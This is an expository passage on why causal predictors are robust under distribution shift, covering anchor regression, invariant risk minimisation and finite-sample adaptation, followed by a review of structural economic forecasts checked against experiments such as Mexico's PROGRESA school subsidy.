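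Their third question was what the Federal Reserve could have done about inflation after the summer of 2021, and the answer depended heavily on the model. In standard models, promises about future interest rates would have lowered inflation with little or no short-run loss of output. The results were nearly the same whether the model had one representative household or many different ones. In a model where firms pay less attention to the distant future when they set prices, the same promises had almost no effect. All of these models match the estimated effects of short-lived rate changes, so those estimates could not be used to choose between them.

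## What theory proves about causal predictors under shift

Haavelmo observed that some relations in a system still hold when other parts of it change. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) connects this to a newer result that, under certain assumptions, a model that predicts from the direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case prediction error. *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* (Meinshausen, 2018) also links causality to robustness. The assumptions behind the worst-case result are strong, and a small example shows what goes wrong without them.

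### The worst-case theorem

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all distributions that interventions of any size can produce by acting on any variables except the outcome. Each predictor has some distribution in $\mathcal{F}$ on which its mean squared error is largest. For a linear model with inputs $X$ and outcome $Y$, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, state the result as

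$$b_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_b \max_{F \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}_F\big[(Y - X^{\mathsf T} b)^2\big].$$

The coefficients with the smallest maximum error are the true causal ones, which are zero for every input that isn't a direct cause of $Y$.

Suppose $C$ is a score that summarises the causes of a patient's blood sugar $Y$, and $S$ is a symptom that rises with blood sugar:

$$Y = C + e, \qquad S = Y + n + d.$$

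The noise terms $e$ and $n$ are independent of each other and of $C$, with mean zero and variance 1. The shift $d$ is zero in the training data. A new clinic measures the symptom with an instrument that reads $d$ units too high.

Predicting $Y$ from $C$ alone leaves the error $e$, so the mean squared error is 1 at any $d$. The symptom helps in the training domain because $S - C = e + n$ contains some information about $e$. The best estimate of $e$ is half of this difference, which makes $C + (S - C)/2$ the best predictor. Its error in the new clinic is

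$$0.5 + \frac{d^2}{4}.$$

Restricting the model to causes therefore raises its error by 0.5 under familiar conditions, and lowers it only if $d$ exceeds about 1.41. At $d = 3$, the unrestricted predictor has an error of 2.75.

If the instrument breaks and $S$ becomes pure noise, the inputs carry no information about $e$, so no predictor can have an error below 1. The causal predictor's error is 1 in every domain, so no other predictor has a better worst case. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this argument in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. The causal predictor is optimal in the worst case if at least one possible intervention makes the inputs independent of the unobserved influences on $Y$. Treating everyone's blood pressure in the earlier diabetes example was such an intervention. If no intervention removes this dependence completely,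 the theorem for linear models needs shifts of unlimited size.

A user may care more about average error than about the worst case. Suppose one clinic in a hundred has an instrument that reads 10 units too high and the other instruments are accurate. The unrestricted predictor has an error of 25.5 in that clinic, but its average over all clinics is 0.75, which is below the causal predictor's error of 1. The causal predictor has the lower average error only if the mean of $d^2$ across clinics is above 2.

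### When an assumption fails

The theorem assumes that the outcome's own equation does not change. Suppose a new diet raises everyone's blood sugar by $g$, so that $Y = C + g + e$, while the instrument stays accurate. The causal predictor misses the whole change, and its error is $1 + g^2$. The symptom rises with blood sugar, so the unrestricted predictor captures half of the change, and its error is $0.5 + g^2/4$. The causal predictor is worse at every $g$, including zero. The stable predictor is now $Y = S$, which uses only the symptom. Its error is 1 at every $g$ because it comes only from $n$. To decide which variable to rely on, a builder therefore needs to know which equations are likely to change, as well as which variable is the cause.

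A missing cause can produce the same failure. If diet directly affects blood sugar but nobody recorded it, a change in average diet shifts the relation between $Y$ and the recorded causes by some amount $g$. The symptom carries information about the missing cause, but a model restricted to recorded causes cannot use it.

Hidden confounders create a further problem, because "the causal predictor" can then mean two different things. Suppose an unrecorded gene $H$ raises both the score and blood sugar:

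$$C = H + c, \qquad Y = C + H + e,$$

where $H$, $c$ and $e$ are independent with variance 1. Raising $C$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit, so the true causal slope is 1. But a regression of $Y$ on $C$ gives a slope of 1.5, since people with a high score also tend to have a high $H$. The two slopes perform differently under different changes:

| Change in the new domain | Error with slope 1 | Error with slope 1.5 |
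|---|---|---|
| Someone raises $C$ by $k$ | 2 | $1.5 + k^2/4$ |
| $H$ is higher by $h$ | $2 + h^2$ | $1.5 + h^2/4$ |

The true slope protects against shifts that arise when people intervene on $C$, but it predicts worse at every $h$ when the hidden variable shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example, in which the true causal effect predicts worse than ordinary regression however far the hidden variable moves. Reddy and colleagues describe this same hidden-confounder shift.

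A flexible model that receives only $C$ will learn the slope of 1.5, so restricting inputs to causes is not enough to produce the predictor in the theorem. To find the slope of 1, a researcher needs extra information, such as an outside variable that affects $Y$ only through $C$. Economists call such a variable an instrument, and the draft lottery was meant to be one in the study of military service that Keane criticised. Christiansen and colleagues note that in a linear model with one input, normally distributed noise and no instrument, researchers generally can't determine the true slope from the training data.

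Inputs outside the training range are another difficulty. If $C$ lies between −2 and 2 in the training data, many curves fit equally well there but give different predictions at $C = 5$. Christiansen and colleagues prove that when interventions push inputs beyond the training range, a learner needs strong assumptions about the shape of the causal relation. Their method assumes that the curve continues as a straight line. Human knowledge could supply a better shape, which is a reason to specify equations as well as a list of causes.

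### Bounded shifts and anchor regression

Most instruments are not off by an unlimited amount. Suppose the new clinic's error $d$ is somewhere between $-D$ and $D$, and consider predictors of the form $C + w(S - C)$. The weight $w$ is 0 for the causal predictor and ½ for the best predictor in the training domain. The error is

$$(1 - w)^2 + w^2(1 + d^2).$$

It is largest at $d = \pm D$. The weight $w = 1/(2 + D^2)$ minimizes this maximum, reducing it to $1 - 1/(2 + D^2)$, which is always below 1.

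| Largest shift $D$ | Worst error, $C$ alone | Worst error, weight ½ | Best weight | Worst error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 1/6 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.75 | 1/11 | 0.91 |

For any finite bound $D$ on the shift, some predictor that uses the symptom has a lower worst-case error than the causal predictor. But its advantage shrinks as $D$ grows, and the user has to choose $D$ in advance. A predictor with a weight chosen for $D$ has a larger error than the causal predictor when the actual shift $d$ satisfies $d^2 > 2 + 2D^2$. For $D = 2$, this means a shift greater than about 3.16.

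Christiansen and colleagues prove that, in general, a predictor tuned to one set of interventions can do worse than the causal function when the real interventions fall outside that set. They also construct a case in which the training data don't determine how strongly a hidden variable will affect the outcome after an intervention. In that case, any linear predictor other than the causal one can have arbitrarily large error under some model consistent with the training data. A builder who knows very little about future changes therefore has a reason to prefer the causal predictor.

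Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression for builders who know more. The method requires an "anchor" $A$, an outside variable that makes the training data vary, such as the clinic or the year in which someone collected them. Other variables in the system must not influence the anchor. The objective is

$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^{\mathsf T} b)\big)^2\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P_A(Y - X^{\mathsf T} b)\big)^2\Big].$$

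Here $P_A$ keeps the part of the prediction error that a linear function of the anchor can predict, and $\mathrm{Id} - P_A$ keeps the rest. If a model tends to predict too high in one clinic and too low in another, the $P_A$ term is large. The number $\gamma$ sets how heavily the method penalises such differences, and $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares.

In the blood sugar example, suppose the training data come from two clinics of equal size, whose instruments read one unit too high and one unit too low. The objective becomes

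$$(1 - w)^2 + w^2 + \gamma w^2,$$

which is exactly the worst-case error for shifts with $d^2 \le \gamma$. The solution is $w = 1/(2 + \gamma)$, the same weight as before with $\gamma$ in place of $D^2$. As $\gamma$ grows, the weight on the symptom falls to zero and anchor regression approaches the causal predictor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this equality holds for linear systems in general. Minimising the penalised error on training data also minimises the worst error over shifts up to a size set by $\gamma$, in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data.

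Those directions matter as much as the size. If the two clinics differ in diet, so that the anchor shifts $Y$ itself by one unit up or down, the same objective gives

$$w = \frac{1 + \gamma}{2 + \gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 4$ the weight on the symptom is 5/6, compared with 1/6 when the instruments differed. A larger penalty now moves the model away from the cause. Anchor regression thus adapts to shifts that the causal theorem excludes, but it is not guaranteed to protect against kinds of change that did not occur across the training clinics.

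Anchor regression also helps when there is a hidden confounder. In one of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples, where an input shifts by 1.8 units, their equations give a squared error of 5 for the true causal slope, 4.66 for ordinary regression and 4.28 for anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$. The causal slope has a lower error than anchor regression only when the shift is larger than about 3.5 units. Anchor regression coincides with a family of estimators that econometricians had long used to estimate structural parameters.

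### Learning what is stable from several domains

A builder who doesn't know the causes can look for relations that stay the same across several training domains. Bühlmann describes one such method, invariant causal prediction, which he developed with Jonas Peters and Nicolai Meinshausen. It tests every subset of the inputs. A subset passes if the outcome's distribution given those inputs appears to be the same in all the domains. The method keeps only the inputs that belong to every passing subset. If the domains don't act directly on the outcome and there are no hidden confounders, then with a chosen probability, such as 95%, it keeps only direct causes.

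This caution can leave few or no inputs to predict with. If the training clinics differ only in their instruments, blood sugar has the same distribution in all of them, so the empty subset passes too. Since no input belongs to the empty subset, the method discards $C$ along with $S$. In a test on 6,170 yeast genes, it found only eight significant causal links, six of which matched strong effects in experiments held out from the analysis. If the domains act directly on the outcome, then with enough data the method will reject every subset and return no causes rather than false ones.

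Testing subsets does not work for inputs such as images, where a single pixel is neither a cause nor a symptom. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation for such data. The method learns a representation $\Phi$ of the input together with a classifier $\beta$ that uses it. Its goal is a representation for which the same classifier is the best one in every training domain. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the practical version of its objective as

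$$\min_{\Phi, \beta} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi, \beta) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_\beta R^e(\Phi, \beta) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

$R^e$ is the average loss, or risk, in domain $e$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training domains. The gradient $\nabla_\beta R^e$ measures how much a small change to the classifier would reduce the risk in that domain. It is zero if the classifier is already the best one there, so the second term penalises classifiers that a small change would improve in at least one domain. Risk extrapolation, by David Krueger and colleagues, instead penalises the variance of $R^e$ across domains, which pushes the model towards equal risk in all of them.

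Suppose the training clinics have $d = 0$ and $d = 2$. The best weight on $S - C$ is 1/2 in one clinic and 1/6 in the other, so no classifier that uses the symptom can be the best in both. With $C$ alone, the best predictor is the same in both clinics, so it satisfies the constraint of invariant risk minimisation. Risk extrapolation also leads to $C$ alone, because the two clinics' errors differ by $4w^2$, which is zero only when $w = 0$. Ordinary training on the pooled data would give $w = 1/4$. But if the clinics differed only in their patients' values of $C$, the symptom would be equally useful in both, and neither penalty would push its weight towards zero.

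Both methods can also fail when the symptoms do shift. Add a second symptom and suppose that, across the two training clinics, its shift is always twice as large as the first one's:

$$S_1 = Y + n_1 + d, \qquad S_2 = Y + n_2 + 2d.$$

The shift cancels in the combination $T = 2S_1 - S_2$, which equals $Y + 2n_1 - n_2$. A predictor that gives weight 1/6 to $T - C$ has an error of 0.83 in both clinics. It satisfies both penalties and has a lower error than the causal predictor, so both methods select it. In a new clinic where only the first symptom shifts, by an amount $d$, its error is $0.83 + d^2/9$, which grows without limit as $d$ grows. A third training clinic in which the symptoms shifted in a different proportion would have exposed the problem.

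Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that invariant risk minimisation can fail when there are too few training domains. In their model, the label produces invariant features, whose relation to it is the same in every domain, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to it varies. The learner sees unlimited data from each of $E$ domains. When the observed input is a linear function of these features, invariant risk minimisation finds the right predictor if $E > d_e$. If $E \le d_e$, its solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only environmental features can have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. Image data may have thousands of environmental features and come from only a few domains.

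Their result for non-linear models is more negative. They show that a predictor can almost perfectly satisfy the penalised objective and agree with the invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ordinary model in a sufficiently different domain. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed in that domain, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. They prove that such a predictor exists, but not how often training would find it. They extend these results to risk extrapolation and similar methods.

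*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for why these methods often don't beat ordinary training on benchmarks. It lists conditions that would guarantee success in every domain, such as a representation that depends only on causal factors, or training domains that cover every combination of causal and other factors. With only a few training domains, nobody can check whether these conditions hold. A method that tries to remove differences between domains may also erase causal information a good predictor needs.

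These failures arise when the causes have to be learned from data. A doctor who knew that $S_1$ and $S_2$ were symptoms could have excluded both, however few clinics there were. In theory, then, human knowledge can help, provided that it is correct and the outcome's own equation stays the same.

### A few cases from the new domain

A builder can often collect some labelled cases from the new domain before relying on a model there. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study how much causal knowledge helps in that situation. The builder has plenty of data from the old domain, $n_Q$ labelled cases from the new one, and a list of sets of inputs that might have a stable relation to the outcome. For each set, the builder fits one linear model to the old data. Partial causal knowledge reduces the number of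 sets on the list.

Their main example adds a second symptom to the kind of system above. They present it as predicting skin cancer, with one symptom that differs between populations with different skin tones and another that doesn't. If the first symptom shifts by $t$, the errors in the new domain are:

| Inputs | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 0.5 |
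| Causes and both symptoms | $0.33 + t^2/9$ |

The model with only the causes always does worse than the model that also includes the stable symptom, and it does better than the model with everything only when $t$ exceeds about 2.45. For shifts below 1.22, the model with everything is the best of the three. Here, a list of causes is useful mainly as a starting point for the better list of stable inputs, and building that list requires knowing what shifts.

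To benefit from the candidates, the builder has to tell good ones from bad ones using the new cases. Let $\Delta$ be the risk margin, the difference in new-domain error between the best candidate and another, and let $K$ be the number of candidates. Kostin and colleagues prove that their procedure can exploit the list if

$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\log K}{n_Q},$$

where $\gtrsim$ means "larger than a constant times". The old data must also be plentiful, the shift in inputs limited, and the number of new cases at least roughly proportional to the number of inputs.

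At $t = 1.5$, the margin between the model that uses every input and the one that uses only the stable inputs is 0.083. At $t = 3$ it is 0.83, so the builder needs about a tenth as many new cases to tell them apart. Causal knowledge is therefore easiest to use when the shift is large. It also reduces the number of cases needed by shortening the list of models to compare, but that number grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. In this example, knowing the graph and which variables shift cuts the list from all 16 subsets of the four inputs to two, which reduces the number of cases required in the bound by at most a factor of four.

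The procedure first fits a model to half of the new cases and rejects any candidate that differs too much from it. If no candidate is left, it returns the model fitted to the new cases. Otherwise it combines the remaining candidates using the other half of the data, rejects those far from the combination, and repeats. Its guarantee is never worse, up to a constant, than the guarantee for learning from the new cases alone. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases can require a margin of order $1/\sqrt{n_Q}$. With 100 new cases, that is about 0.1, compared with about 0.01 for the procedure, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

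Kostin and colleagues also prove that a margin condition is unavoidable. With two candidates, no algorithm can reliably get the benefit of the better one if $n_Q$ is smaller than a constant divided by $\Delta$, even with unlimited old data. They leave open whether the $\log K$ factor is necessary for longer lists. In simulations of the four-input example, four new cases were too few at medium shifts, and longer lists increased the errors. With eight cases, the errors were much closer to the stable model's.

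They then tested the procedure on real measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which researchers can change lamps, filters and sensors. The task was to predict one light sensor's reading after an intervention absent from the training data. The model trained on pooled old data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had low error with few new cases, and with more cases it did better than picking the best-scoring candidate. In a related test on images from the tunnel, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation learned very similar models, and both had high error. In that test, picking the best-scoring candidate sometimes did worse than learning from the new cases alone, but the new procedure avoided this problem.

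A third test used the activity of ten genes in human cells. Invariant causal prediction did not accept any set of inputs, probably because many unobserved genes influenced the observed ones. The procedure therefore had to start from all 512 subsets of the nine inputs, with no causal knowledge. It did not receive a human-specified list of causes in any of the three tests, so the results support the method of choosing among candidates more than they support human-specified causes. The researchers also set the procedure's constants by a rule of thumb that doesn't guarantee the conditions of their theorem.

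### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that matter for its goal. Regret is the difference between the agent's performance and the best possible performance under a given shift. As regret falls to zero, the approximation becomes exact. The result applies to an agent that learns which shift has occurred and may change its behaviour accordingly. The proof shows how to reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions, by observing where they switch as the shifts vary. It assumes that the decisions don't alter the variables in the model.

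The blood sugar example makes the result less surprising. An agent that knows the instrument reads $d$ units too high can subtract $d$ from $S$ before using it, and its error is 0.5 at every $d$. If blood sugar itself has risen by $g$, the agent should use the reading unchanged and add $g$ to its forecast from the causes. The average of $S$ could rise by the same amount in both cases, so the agent has to know where the change occurred. The predictor that uses only $C$ doesn't need to know this, because it ignores $S$. Its error is 1 at every $d$, which is 0.5 worse than the best possible.

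Richens and Everitt's theorem does not require anyone to specify the causal variables. A flexible model could in principle learn them from sufficiently varied data and meet the same condition. The theorem doesn't establish that ordinary training will produce such a model. Rosenfeld and colleagues' results show that a method designed to find stable relations can miss them when it is trained on too few domains.

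## Structural forecasts checked against policy experiments

Economists can use a policy experiment to test whether a structural model's assumptions are good enough for forecasting. In hold-out validation, they estimate the model without data on the people who received a new policy, forecast the policy's effect on them, and compare the forecast with the measured effect. Randomised trials are the best way to test structural models, although economists in the credibility revolution promoted them as an alternative to such models.

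If a government subsidises schooling in a random selection of villages, an economist can fit a model of family decisions to the remaining villages, add the subsidy to the model, and forecast attendance in the subsidised villages. Because the government chose at random, both groups of villages have the same mix of incomes, tastes and hidden confounders, apart from chance differences. If the forecast error is larger than chance allows, differences between the people can't be the reason, so Todd and Wolpin attribute the error to the model. A nationwide reform gives a weaker test, since a recession in the same year could create or hide a forecast error. Because randomisation changes the policy but keeps the population the same, an accurate forecast is not evidence that the model would work in another country.

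Hold-outs also guard against overfitting by economists, who often revise a model many times until it fits. Frank Schorfheide and Kenneth Wolpin analysed this problem in a 2016 theoretical model, in which a policymaker rewards two modellers for how well their models fit. Modellers who have all the data can tailor their models to it. In a numerical example, the policymaker did best by holding back half the sample and giving the modellers only the treated group or only the control group.

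Sometimes the control group lacks information that the model needs. For example, data from a place without a benefit can't show how ashamed people would feel to claim it. Economists can then fit the model to the treated group and forecast the control group. Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan did this in 2012 with an experiment in rural India, in which 60 of 120 schools used cameras to check teachers' attendance and paid them according to the days they attended. Their model, fitted to those 60 schools, accurately forecast attendance in the others. They then used it to design a pay scheme that they forecast would produce the same attendance at 22% lower cost, but the experiment did not test that forecast.

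### The early tests

Daniel McFadden and colleagues made one of the first such forecasts, for the BART railway in the San Francisco Bay Area. Before it opened, they estimated how commuters weighed cost against travel time when choosing between existing ways of getting to work. Their model described each option by features such as cost and travel time, so they could add BART by entering its fares and travel times. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2000), McFadden reports a forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of commuting trips. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual share was 6.2%. He acknowledges that such accuracy was partly luck, given the forecast's margin of error.

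In 1985, David Wise tested a model of housing demand against a randomised experiment that offered rent subsidies to some low-income families. He estimated the model from the control families alone, forecast the subsidy's effect, and compared the forecast with the experimental result. Todd and Wolpin know of no earlier hold-out test that used a randomised experiment, and of no other until their own work two decades later.

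*Three Models of Retirement* (1992) tested the forecasts of three models against a change in one company's pension plan. The plan gave workers a strong incentive to stay until 55 and to leave before 65. In 1982 the company offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise fitted the models to data from before the offer. One was a probit, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes. In the other two, workers compared the value of retiring now with the value of waiting. Both of these forecast the response to the bonus considerably better than the probit did, but the more elaborate one, a full dynamic programming model, did no better than the simpler one.

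In *The Career Decisions of Young Men* (1997), Michael Keane and Wolpin fitted a structural model to the occupations of American men aged 16 to 26 and used it to forecast occupations at ages 27 to 44. It forecast white-collar employment better than a non-structural model did, but blue-collar employment worse. A version in which the men ignored the future did not give credible forecasts. No policy changed in this test. Careers follow strong age trends, and a model that builds in those trends can forecast fairly well even if its account of people's decisions is wrong.

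### Forecasting a school subsidy from children's wages

Mexico's PROGRESA programme began in 1997 and paid poor rural families for each child who regularly attended school. The payments started in grade 3 at 70 pesos a month and rose to 225 pesos for boys and 255 for girls in grade 9. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive it and 186 to serve as controls.

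*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003; published as an article in 2006) used differences in children's wages to forecast the subsidy's effect without data on subsidised families. School was already free, so the control villages had no price differences that could show how families respond to a subsidy. The paper used wages instead because a family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned, and that amount varied.

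Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, give the argument in its simplest form. Let $y$ be the family's other income, $w$ the wage the child could earn, and $s$ equal 1 if the child attends school and 0 if the child works. The family can consume

$$c = y + w(1 - s).$$

A subsidy $\tau$ for attendance changes this to

$$c = y + w(1 - s) + \tau s = (y + \tau) + (w - \tau)(1 - s).$$

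The last expression is the original budget with income raised by $\tau$ and the child's wage lowered by $\tau$, so a subsidised family should behave like an unsubsidised family with those two values. For example, a family with the sample's median monthly income of 660 pesos and median possible child wage of 550 might be offered a subsidy of 210 for a daughter in grade 7. It can consume 870 pesos if she attends school and 1,210 if she works. An unsubsidised family with an income of 870 and a child wage of 340 has the same choice, and some families like that may live in the control villages.

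Todd and Wolpin compared such families within the control group, without assuming any particular formula for tastes. They forecast that the subsidy would raise enrolment among girls aged 12 to 15 by 8.9 percentage points, and the measured effect was 11.3 points. For boys of the same ages, the forecast was 2.1 points and the measured effect was 2.8. The boys' forecast was close because two larger errors nearly cancelled. At ages 12 and 13, the forecast was zero and the measured effect was 4.9 points. At ages 14 and 15, the forecast was 5.7 points and the measured effect was 1.6.

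This method also lacks data for many children, especially at larger subsidies. At the actual subsidy, about a tenth of the children had no comparable families in the control group. At a subsidy 50% larger, the share was 38% for girls and about 60% for boys. The algebra also fails if children can stay at home without working. Before the subsidy, a family can consume the same amount whether a child is at school or at home. With the subsidy, consumption differs by $\tau$ between the two options, and no unsubsidised family faces that choice. An economist then has to specify the family's preferences to forecast the subsidy's effect.

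### What the full PROGRESA model got right

The model in the 2003 paper does specify them. Each year a married couple decides whether to try for another child and which of their children will attend school, stay at home or, from age 12, work for pay. They look ahead when they choose:

$$V_t(\Omega_t) = \max_k \Big\{ U_k(\Omega_t) + \delta\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(\Omega_{t+1}) \mid \Omega_t, k\big] \Big\}.$$

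Here $\Omega_t$ describes the family's situation, including the children's ages and schooling, and $k$ is one combination of choices. $U_k$ is the immediate benefit of that combination, and $\delta$ is the weight on the future. Todd and Wolpin estimated the preferences from control families and from families in the treatment villages before the payments began. They then added the subsidy to the family's budget and solved the problem again with the same preferences.

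The model forecast that 74.9% of girls and 77.1% of boys aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages would attend school, and 74.4% and 76.3% did. These forecasts were very accurate, given that the data included no similar programme. The errors were larger for children who had finished grade 6 but were behind for their age, whose attendance the model overstated by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

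However, a policymaker wants to know how much a subsidy *changes* attendance, and the model predicted that less accurately. The table adds the model's forecasts for the control villages, taken from *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (Chen, 2018), which reprints them.

| Attendance in 1998, ages 12–15 | Girls, actual | Girls, forecast | Boys, actual | Boys, forecast |
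|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control villages | 66.5% | 61.8% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Subsidised villages | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| Difference | 7.9 points | 13.1 points | 3.8 points | 8.3 points |

The model understated attendance without the subsidy and overstated the subsidy's effect, and the two errors cancelled in its forecast of attendance with the subsidy. Adjusting for differences that existed between the villages before the programme changes the measured effects to 10.3 points for girls and 3.1 for boys, and the model's to 12.9 and 9.1. Todd and Wolpin instead calculated the effect by subtracting actual attendance without the subsidy from forecast attendance with it. For girls in the treatment villages this gave 10.1 points, within their range of experimental estimates. The method still overstated the effect for boys.

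The model was still useful for evaluating policies the experiment could not test. Nearly all children attended grades 3 to 5, so payments for those grades had little direct effect on attendance. Todd and Wolpin forecast that dropping those payments and raising the others by 43% would cost the same and increase the programme's effect on completed schooling by about a quarter. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago, using quite a different model of the same programme, also forecast a large benefit from moving money to older children. The experiment could not test such a change because Mexican law did not allow the government to offer different payments to different eligible families.

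### Two forecasts that missed

When PROGRESA expanded to cities, Manuela Angelucci and Attanasio (2013) tested a standard model of food demand. Families usually spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they grow richer, so the model predicted that the transfers would lower this share, but it rose. The programme paid the money to women, and the economists suspected that this had changed who decided how the family spent it. In households headed by single women, where the transfer could not shift power between spouses, the estimated relation between the household's budget and its food share stayed stable. The standard model treats a family as one decision-maker, so it had no variable for what the policy apparently changed. The cities had no randomised experiment, so the comparison relied on matching similar localities.

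The other miss came from Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, which supplemented the earnings of long-term welfare recipients for up to three years if they found full-time work within twelve months. Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith set up a job-search model with data from the control group in two provinces. Its forecast of how many people would move from welfare to work was very close to the experimental result in British Columbia but too high in New Brunswick. Adding the treated group to the data changed the model's parameters only in New Brunswick, as one would expect if only that version was misspecified.

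### Machine learning on the same villages

Chen used the PROGRESA data to compare Todd and Wolpin's model with five machine learning methods: two kinds of decision tree, a penalised regression called LASSO, a random forest, and AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers. Chen trained the methods on the control villages in 1997 and 1998 and the treatment villages in 1997, before any payments, and tested them on the treatment villages in 1998. Subsidised families were therefore held out of the training data.

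All five methods had a lower average error (2.15 to 2.54 points) than the structural model (2.76). Chen concludes that the Lucas critique may not matter much in practice for this kind of policy.

The figures don't support that conclusion well. Chen averaged the errors over eight overlapping groups of children, weighting each group equally. The structural model did worse because of the two smallest groups, the older boys and girls who were behind in school. Without those two groups, its average error is 1.1 points, compared with 2.0 to 3.0 for the machine learning methods. For girls aged 12 to 15 as a whole, the structural forecast was off by 0.5 points and the others by 2.7 to 5.8.

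A more basic problem is that Chen scored forecasts of attendance, not of the subsidy's effect. Neither decision tree's forecasts changed with the subsidy, yet both trees beat the structural model on Chen's measure. For boys aged 12 to 15, the simpler tree overstated attendance by 9.5 points in the 1998 control villages, which were in its training data, but was off by only 0.6 points in the subsidised villages, which were not. This appears to be because two errors cancelled. Such a tree gives each child the most common outcome among similar children, so where 70% attend it may count all of them as attending. It also did not account for the subsidy, which raised actual attendance towards that overestimate.

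The other methods could respond to the subsidy only as extra income, because Chen's inputs included parents' income but neither children's wages nor the price of schooling. In Todd and Wolpin's simulations, giving families extra income without requiring attendance had only about a fifth of the original programme's effect on schooling, although it cost far more. If these simulations are right, the other methods omitted the main reason the subsidy works, which is that families must send their children to school to receive it.

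Chen also simulated families year by year from marriage, using only what was known at that date. The structural model's errors were within about 10 points, while some machine learning errors were close to 40. The machine learning version had to chain together separate models of income, pregnancy, school attendance and failing a grade, and their errors accumulated. These simulations show an advantage of structure when data are scarce, but they don't test a change in policy because they covered only unsubsidised families.

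### Choosing who should receive transfers in Morocco

Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, judged forecasts by the decisions they would lead to. They imagined a planner in Morocco deciding which children should be eligible for school payments. The planner had the full results of Mexico's experiment, but the only Moroccan data covered children who received no payments. They then used a real Moroccan experiment to assess how good each decision would have been.

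The planner counts the value of extra enrolment and subtracts the cost of the payments. For children aged 10 and over, a year of payments costs about 15% of the estimated value of a year of school. If $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are enrolment with and without payments, the planner should include a group when

$$0.85\,\mathbb{E}[Y_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0] \ge 0.$$

Raising enrolment from 60% to 75% passes this test because 0.85 × 75 is 63.75, which is more than 60, but raising it from 95% to 100% fails because nearly all the money goes to families whose children would have attended anyway.

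Gechter and colleagues compared four methods:

| Method | Main source of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average effects by age and sex | Mexican experiment | Treated 13% of children; among the two best |
| Random forest | Mexican experiment | Treated more children; significantly worse after costs |
| Flexible version of the wage-and-income argument | Untreated Moroccan children | Only slightly better than treating everyone |
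| Dynamic structural model | Untreated Moroccan children | Treated almost nobody; among the two best |

The difference between the two best methods was not statistically significant. Compared with paying for every child, the age-and-sex rule raised enrolment by 3.5 points less but did 6.5 points better after costs. Gechter and colleagues suspect that the random forest learned details of how PROGRESA worked in Mexico that did not apply in Morocco. The flexible structural method used the same budget algebra as the earlier PROGRESA forecasts, but its estimates were too unstable.

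One structural method finished near the top and the other near the bottom, and the same was true of the two methods that extrapolated from Mexico. In each pair, the method with more freedom to fit the data did worse. The dynamic model's success calls for some caution, because the payments were barely worth their cost for any group. A method that always recommended doing nothing would have scored about as well, much as the model that always predicts "no diabetes" looked robust in the earlier example. Gechter and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they come from a single pair of countries. Comparisons of how models of risk-taking transfer between groups of people cover many more pairs.

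### Selective publication and a forecast made in advance

This is a small body of evidence, and much of it depends on one programme's experiment, PROGRESA. Todd and Wolpin's two forecasts, Chen's reanalysis and the Moroccan exercise all use it. So does a study by Phillippe Leite, Ambar Narayan and Emmanuel Skoufias, who found that a much simpler model, which does not assume that families plan ahead, also gave reliable forecasts in Mexico and Ecuador. Many of the tests do not compare the structural model with a flexible one, so they show that a structural forecast was accurate but not that the structure made it accurate. They also provide little evidence of how much the constraint reduced accuracy under familiar conditions.

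Successful tests may also be easier to publish. Suppose economists run 20 hold-out tests and half succeed. If journals publish all ten successes and two of the ten failures, readers will see a success rate of 83%. The food-demand and New Brunswick results show that some failures get published, but nobody knows how many don't.

A related problem is that the people building a model often already know the experiment's results. Todd had co-written an analysis of PROGRESA's effects by 2000, before the hold-out paper appeared. A reader can't rule out that this knowledge influenced some of the many choices such a model requires, though it doesn't mean that she and Wolpin adjusted their model to match the results.

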